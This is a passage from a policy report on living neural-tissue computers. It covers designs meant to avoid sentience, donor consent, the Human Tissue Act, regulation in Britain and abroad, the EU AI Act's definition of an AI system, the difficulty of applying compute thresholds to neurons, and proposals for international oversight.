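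### Tissue designed not to feel

Engineers could try to avoid the conflict by building tissue that can't be sentient. Birch's work suggests some rules, such as growing no brainstem or midbrain and never joining a thalamus to a cortex. Engineers might also use cerebellar neurons, since there is strong evidence that the cerebellum doesn't generate conscious experience in people. Laboratories already grow cerebellar organoids, and the cerebellum helps to control movement and to predict what an action will feel like, both of which would be useful in a robot.

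That evidence comes from cerebellums inside whole brains, but it might not apply to cerebellar tissue that engineers had trained to run a machine. The most permissive of Birch's five positions also depends on what a structure does. If sentience comes from combining information about the world with the system's own needs to choose an action, engineers could create sentience in any type of neuron by training tissue to do that. The tissue's anatomy would therefore become less reassuring as the tissue became more capable.

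Engineers could instead leave out anything resembling reward or punishment, hoping that any experience the tissue has would be neither good nor bad. Reservoir computing comes closest to this, because the tissue needs no feedback. This approach would also make the system easier to oversee. But they would give up learning in the tissue, which is a large part of the reason for using living neurons.

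Nobody could confirm that either design had worked, because testing for the absence of sentience requires the same hallmarks as testing for its presence. The tissue would also keep changing after it passed inspection. A design rule could still make suffering less likely with few drawbacks, and give reviewers something definite to check. If a company wanted to add a brainstem because its tissue learned better with one, it would have to request a review before growing one.

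## Which rules and institutions apply

In Britain, a company could grow neural tissue with a working brainstem without asking any regulator for permission. British law regulates how people donate cells and how scientists experiment on animals, but it has few rules for tissue grown in a dish.

Suppose a British company makes a stem-cell line from a donor's blood, grows neurons from it on a chip, and rents the chip to customers over the internet. The first four rows of this table follow the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. The rest are inferences from general law, which was not written for living computers.

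| Step | What applies in Britain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the blood | Human Tissue Act: consent and licensed storage | How much the donor knew about later uses |
| Making the stem-cell line | No statute, for lines from blood or skin | Who may use the line, and for what |
| Growing the neurons | No statute and no regulator | How complex the tissue may become |
| Reviewing the research | University committees and funders | Companies that have neither |
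| Selling the machine | Ordinary product-safety and contract law | Whether each culture works as advertised |
| Renting it out | The platform's own terms | What customers do with the tissue |
| Disposal | Workplace-safety and waste rules | How to kill the tissue, and whether to |

### Where the Human Tissue Act stops

Parliament passed the Human Tissue Act in 2004, after scandals in which hospitals had kept organs without proper consent. The Act covers "relevant material", meaning material that includes human cells, apart from eggs and sperm, but excludes anything created outside the human body. So it covers a donor's blood sample but not the stem-cell line made from it or the culture grown from that line, although all three carry the donor's genes. The Nuffield Council points out that legislators in 2004 had no reason to imagine neural organoids.

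The rules also depend on where the cells come from. To use an embryonic line from the UK Stem Cell Bank, a researcher needs approval from the bank's steering committee. A line made from blood or skin needs no such approval, so two chips with nearly identical neurons can receive different scrutiny. This distinction makes sense if the concern is the embryo, but it doesn't address what the tissue might become.

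The animal-research law applies when a scientist transplants an organoid into a rat, but not when they connect the same organoid to a robot. For the transplant, the scientist needs a personal licence, a project licence and a licensed laboratory.

### What donors agreed to

Most donors give *broad consent*, which lets researchers use their cells in future studies not yet planned. According to Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, many researchers work with cell lines from such donors, who may not know that their cells could become organoids. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who helped convene the Asilomar meeting, says controversial uses need "something more than just a blanket consent". The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* adds that organoids can live for 1,000 days or more, which makes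 their uses hard to foresee.

Computing is especially far from what most donors would have had in mind. Someone who gave skin cells to help autism research might not want them used to detect fraud in a data centre. Participants in the Asilomar Conference expected some donors to object to "artificial life" or human-machine hybrids, or to feel that this use offends the dignity of human tissue. The participants did not agree on what donors should be told.

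Companies seem to differ in how they obtain cells. The Spectator reports that Cortical Labs uses blood from "eager" donors who, according to Kagan, include the company's founder. It also reports that some other biocomputing companies buy material from donors who probably don't know how their cells are used. FinalSpark buys its stem cells from a clinic in Japan, and the donors are anonymous, according to a news report reposted on Slashdot. Anonymity isn't evidence of bad consent, since the donors may have been well informed, but it means FinalSpark couldn't easily go back and ask them. The newborn boys whose cells went into DishBrain could not have consented, so somebody else had to decide for them.

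The Nuffield Council notes that if donors withdraw consent after a laboratory has made a cell line from their cells, the withdrawal may have no practical effect. Laboratories don't routinely keep the information that would link a line to its donor, though the cells can never be truly anonymous because they contain the donor's DNA.

One remedy is *dynamic consent*, in which a bank keeps in touch with donors and asks them about new uses. Another is *tiered consent*, in which donors choose from a list at the start. Both cost more, and some people would rather not hear from the bank again. The evidence on what donors want is mixed. In a British exercise in 2017, some participants thought limits on broad consent could put them off taking part. In a later exercise in several European countries, most participants wanted some restrictions and asked for information about ownership and who would receive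 the profits.

The best argument for broad consent is that scientists can't predict what they will want to study in ten years. That argument doesn't help a computing company much, because it already knows what it wants the cells for. The company also needs very few donors, since a single stem-cell line can supply neurons for years. Asking a handful of people for specific permission is a small burden for a company that sells machines at $35,000 each. Specific permission is harder to get for older lines, but a cell bank could refuse to supply them for computing unless the original consent form mentioned commercial use.

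### Why the Nuffield Council would wait

The Nuffield Council made nine recommendations in May 2026, and none called for legislation on neural organoids now. Its main reason is that present organoids lack the complexity that might make them sentient, so a new statute would be disproportionate. The Council also worries that Parliament moves so slowly that a law about one technology could be out of date by the time it took effect, and that such a law could miss a similar technology with the same problems. Legislating too early may block useful research, but if Parliament waits too long, a scandal could push it into a hasty law.

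The Council therefore wants the government to work out in advance flexible ways of regulating new biotechnologies. In the meantime, it proposes that tissue banks, regulators, funders and journals write shared guidance, including a list of features that should lead to closer ethical review, and that research institutions, including commercial ones, log every organoid project. The Council would also like a national register, but admits that no organisation is an obvious choice to host it and that nobody could compel researchers to submit data without new legislation.

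This plan is sensible for universities, which already have ethics committees and depend on funders who can insist on good practice. It is less convincing for computing companies. The Council observes that private research may lack established ethics review, and a company with its own money can ignore guidance. Some problems also don't depend on sentience, such as a donor objecting to an unexpected use of their cells. A short law requiring companies to register their neural tissue and state its purpose would avoid most of the Council's objections, because it wouldn't restrict any research. It would also provide the information the Council says it needs to judge whether stronger rules are necessary.

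### Research review in other countries

American rules depend heavily on who funds the research. According to the Nuffield Council, federal policy restricts public funding for research on embryos and embryonic stem cells, but leaves organoids made from adult cells largely unregulated. Privately funded scientists have more freedom, subject to state law.

American universities have up to three committees that might review a project. One protects human research subjects, another protects animals and, at some universities, a third reviews stem-cell work. A culture on a chip is neither a human subject nor an animal, so only the third is well suited to reviewing it. Participants in the Asilomar Conference complained that these committees review one proposal at a time. The committees can't see what hundreds of laboratories are doing collectively, and nobody keeps a central record.

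Where stem-cell committees exist, they rely on guidelines from the International Society for Stem Cell Research. The guidelines sort experiments into those that researchers only have to report, those that need specialist review, and those that nobody should do. Work on organoids that stay in the laboratory falls into the first group, however complex the organoids are. The society has substantially revised its guidelines only three times in 18 years. It cannot punish anyone, and its guidelines have very little force over a company that doesn't need grants. They have real force over academics who do, because universities, funders and journals often require compliance.

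China's written rules go further. In April 2025 a national ethics committee issued guidelines that the Nuffield Council believes are the first in the world specifically about organoids. They call for specialist ethics committees, stricter rules on storing and sharing cells, and new consent from donors when research takes an unexpected direction. Scientists should also use several methods to monitor neural organoids for signs of consciousness. But the guidelines set no numerical limits, so it is hard for a laboratory to know when it has broken the rules.

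The two places with data-centre installations rely on older laws. Singapore's Human Biomedical Research Act of 2015 regulates tissue banks and requires consent and committee review for much research on human tissue. The Act defines this research mostly by medical aims, such as preventing or treating disease. A drug test on a culture could therefore qualify, but renting the same culture for cybersecurity probably would not.

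In Australia, ethics committees review research on human tissue under a national statement on research ethics. State laws generally ban trade in human tissue, except for some processed tissue sold for medical or scientific purposes. It is unclear whether neurons grown from a cell line still count as tissue under these laws, or whether commercial computing is a scientific purpose. Most of the laws date from the 1970s and 1980s, and the Australian Law Reform Commission began reviewing them in 2025.

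### What platforms ask of their customers

Public rules mostly cover only the stages before the tissue goes online, so the platform's own conditions matter a lot. FinalSpark normally charges about $1,000 a month for access to its Neuroplatform. According to the Nuffield Council, users don't have to disclose what they intend to do with the organoids.

Remote access also weakens some of the controls on tissue. The Council recommends that British tissue banks refuse to send cells abroad for projects that British law or ethical standards wouldn't allow. But cloud platforms let customers use tissue without anyone sending them cells. A customer in a country with strict rules can send pulses to tissue in a country with lenient ones without any ethics committee in either country knowing.

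A platform could ask every customer what the work is for in general terms, whether its output will control a physical machine, and whether an ethics committee has approved it. A broad category such as "toxicity testing" would reveal little about a drug company's plans. The platform could then give extra scrutiny to the few customers who wanted to drive a vehicle or provoke pain-like responses. Limits on stimulation would protect both the tissue and the next customer to use it. Customers who buy their own CL1 are harder to supervise, because the seller can't simply cut off their account.

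Disposal receives the least attention. Waste and safety rules protect the people who handle human cells, but no law requires a platform to silence its cultures before killing them.

### Whether a culture is part of an "AI system"

AI law defines its scope by what a system does, so it could cover uses that tissue law misses. Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" designed to operate with some autonomy. The system must infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to.

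The Act's articles don't define "machine-based". In its *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission interprets the term to include biological or organic systems "so long as they provide computational capacity". The guidelines aren't binding, and a court could take a different view.

For many hybrid systems, the Commission's interpretation makes no difference. The encoder in the *Doom* project is an artificial network on an ordinary computer, so the system would meet the definition even if a court ignored the neurons. The interpretation could matter for Zhou and colleagues' food-finding system, whose encoder and decoder follow fixed rules. A recital to the Act, which helps to interpret the articles, excludes systems based only on rules that people wrote. The culture is the part of this system that does the inferring, so if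 it didn't count, the system might fall outside the Act. A company selling a controller like this would have a good reason to argue that its neurons weren't a machine, and the Commission's sentence would be the main argument against that claim.

Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on the Definition of an AI System* picked out that sentence as interesting. Conclusion's *A closer look at the EU AI Act* called it far-reaching, because human brains are also computers in a sense, and a brain implant could blur the boundary between the two. That worry seems exaggerated. The Act covers systems that somebody designed to operate in a certain way, which excludes a patient's brain, and regulators can assess an implant's software separately.

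Meeting the Act's definition creates few duties by itself. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and most of its requirements apply to high-risk uses, such as safety components in certain machines. If a culture controlled such a machine, the operator would need a way to stop it safely. Disconnecting the decoder and switching to a conventional controller could meet this requirement.

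Drift would cause more trouble, because a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which includes a change that affects compliance and that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment. Providers of software that keeps learning can avoid repeated assessments by describing the expected changes in advance, but nobody can do this reliably for tissue. A court might decide that drift isn't a modification because nobody caused the change. If it decided otherwise, a culture could lose its approval because of changes that happened while it was unused in its incubator.

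### Why counting operations doesn't work

Some AI rules apply only to models that took a great deal of computing to train. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ *floating-point operations*, which are calculations on decimal numbers. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

Neurons don't perform floating-point operations, so read literally, the tissue's total is always zero. A regulator could try to convert spikes into operations, but the answer depends almost entirely on the method. Suppose a CL1 holds 800,000 neurons, each with 1,000 connections and firing once a second. Counting one operation each time a spike reaches a synapse gives

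800,000 × 1,000 × 1 = 800 million operations a second

Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the total is 1.3 × 10¹⁶. Alternatively, the regulator could count the operations an artificial network would need to imitate each neuron. If, for illustration, that took 10 billion operations a second per neuron, the total would be ten million times larger.

| Method of counting | One CL1 for six months | 120 units for six months |
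|---|---|---|
| Literal floating-point operations | 0 | 0 |
| One per spike at each synapse | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Work needed to imitate each neuron | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

Melbourne's installation, reported to have 120 units, would be above the European threshold by the last method and nowhere near it by the others. (The units hold separate cultures, so adding them together is questionable anyway.)

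Even with an agreed method of conversion, the thresholds would have two problems. They count the computing used in training, and tissue has no clear point at which training ends. They also rest on the assumption that more computing tends to produce a more capable model, which has been broadly true of large artificial networks. Nobody has shown a similar relationship for cultures, and a culture that struggles to tell four classes of image apart isn't dangerous just because its neurons would take a lot of computing to simulate.

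Regulators could count other things instead:

| Measure | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of living neurons | Easy to estimate when seeding a chip | A poor guide to ability or sentience |
| Number of electrode channels | Printed in the machine's specification | Limits what enters and leaves, not what happens inside |
| Hours in a closed loop | Available from the logs | Counts useless training too |
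| Scores on standard tasks | Measures ability directly | The software may be doing the work |
| How long a skill lasts | Separates brief adaptation from stable learning | Takes time, and testing changes the tissue |
| What the output controls | Closest to the possible harm | Relies on customers to be honest |

The most useful of these for safety today is what the output controls, because even a weak system can hurt someone if it steers a heavy machine. Scores and lasting skills would matter more if tissue became much more capable. Neuron counts could prompt a welfare review, but only alongside checks on the tissue's structure.

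The European Commission can already designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk on grounds other than training compute, including benchmark results and numbers of users. Today's neuron cultures are far too limited to be general-purpose models, so the question isn't urgent. Regulators should still apply the usual thresholds to the software in a hybrid system. Otherwise a company could attach a few neurons to a very large language model and avoid the thresholds by claiming that the combined system can't be measured.

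### What an international body would do

Because cells, data and customers cross borders, the seventy participants in the Asilomar Conference wanted international oversight of neural organoids. They agreed on five functions:

- **Watching the field.** Staff would follow publications, conferences and funding to spot new capabilities early.
- **Bringing people together.** Scientists, ethicists, patients, policymakers and journalists would meet regularly, not only after a scandal.
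- **Writing guidance.** It would cover consent, animal welfare, communication and the features that should trigger closer review.
- **Helping local committees.** A university committee with a difficult case could ask for advice, much as doctors consult a hospital's ethics service.
- **Involving the public.** The body would study what people think about this research and give them reliable information.

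Monitoring the field would be the most valuable of these for living neural computers, since much of the work happens inside companies. It would have to draw on more than published papers, because a company can double the size of its installation or connect it to new machines without publishing anything.

The participants left most practical questions open, including whether to create a new organisation or use an existing one. A new body would have to build its reputation from nothing, while the World Health Organization is vulnerable to international politics and the US National Academies write reports only when someone pays for them. The participants also didn't settle who would choose the members, whom the body would answer to, how often it would meet or who would fund it. Greely told Stanford Law School that most people wanted something to look at the field, but that he saw no "obvious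 consensus on what that should be, or what 'looking at' meant".

They generally preferred guidance to binding rules. The conference report proposes two to three years of work to draft guidelines, set up monitoring and design a permanent organisation. Montojo (2026) argues in *From Principles to Practice* that recent experiments have made the questions more immediate, citing a September study in which human organoids grew extensively in mice and connected with the animals' nervous systems. Montojo leads the Dana Foundation, which helped fund the meeting.

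The participants suggested that journals could demand proof of ethics review, funders could attach conditions to grants, and professional societies could make compliance a condition of membership. But a company that rents out neurons may not need journals, grants or society membership. Cell banks might have more influence, because they could supply stem-cell lines under contracts that required buyers to register each computing use and follow the guidelines. These contracts wouldn't bind companies that make their own lines from volunteers' blood, as Cortical Labs does.
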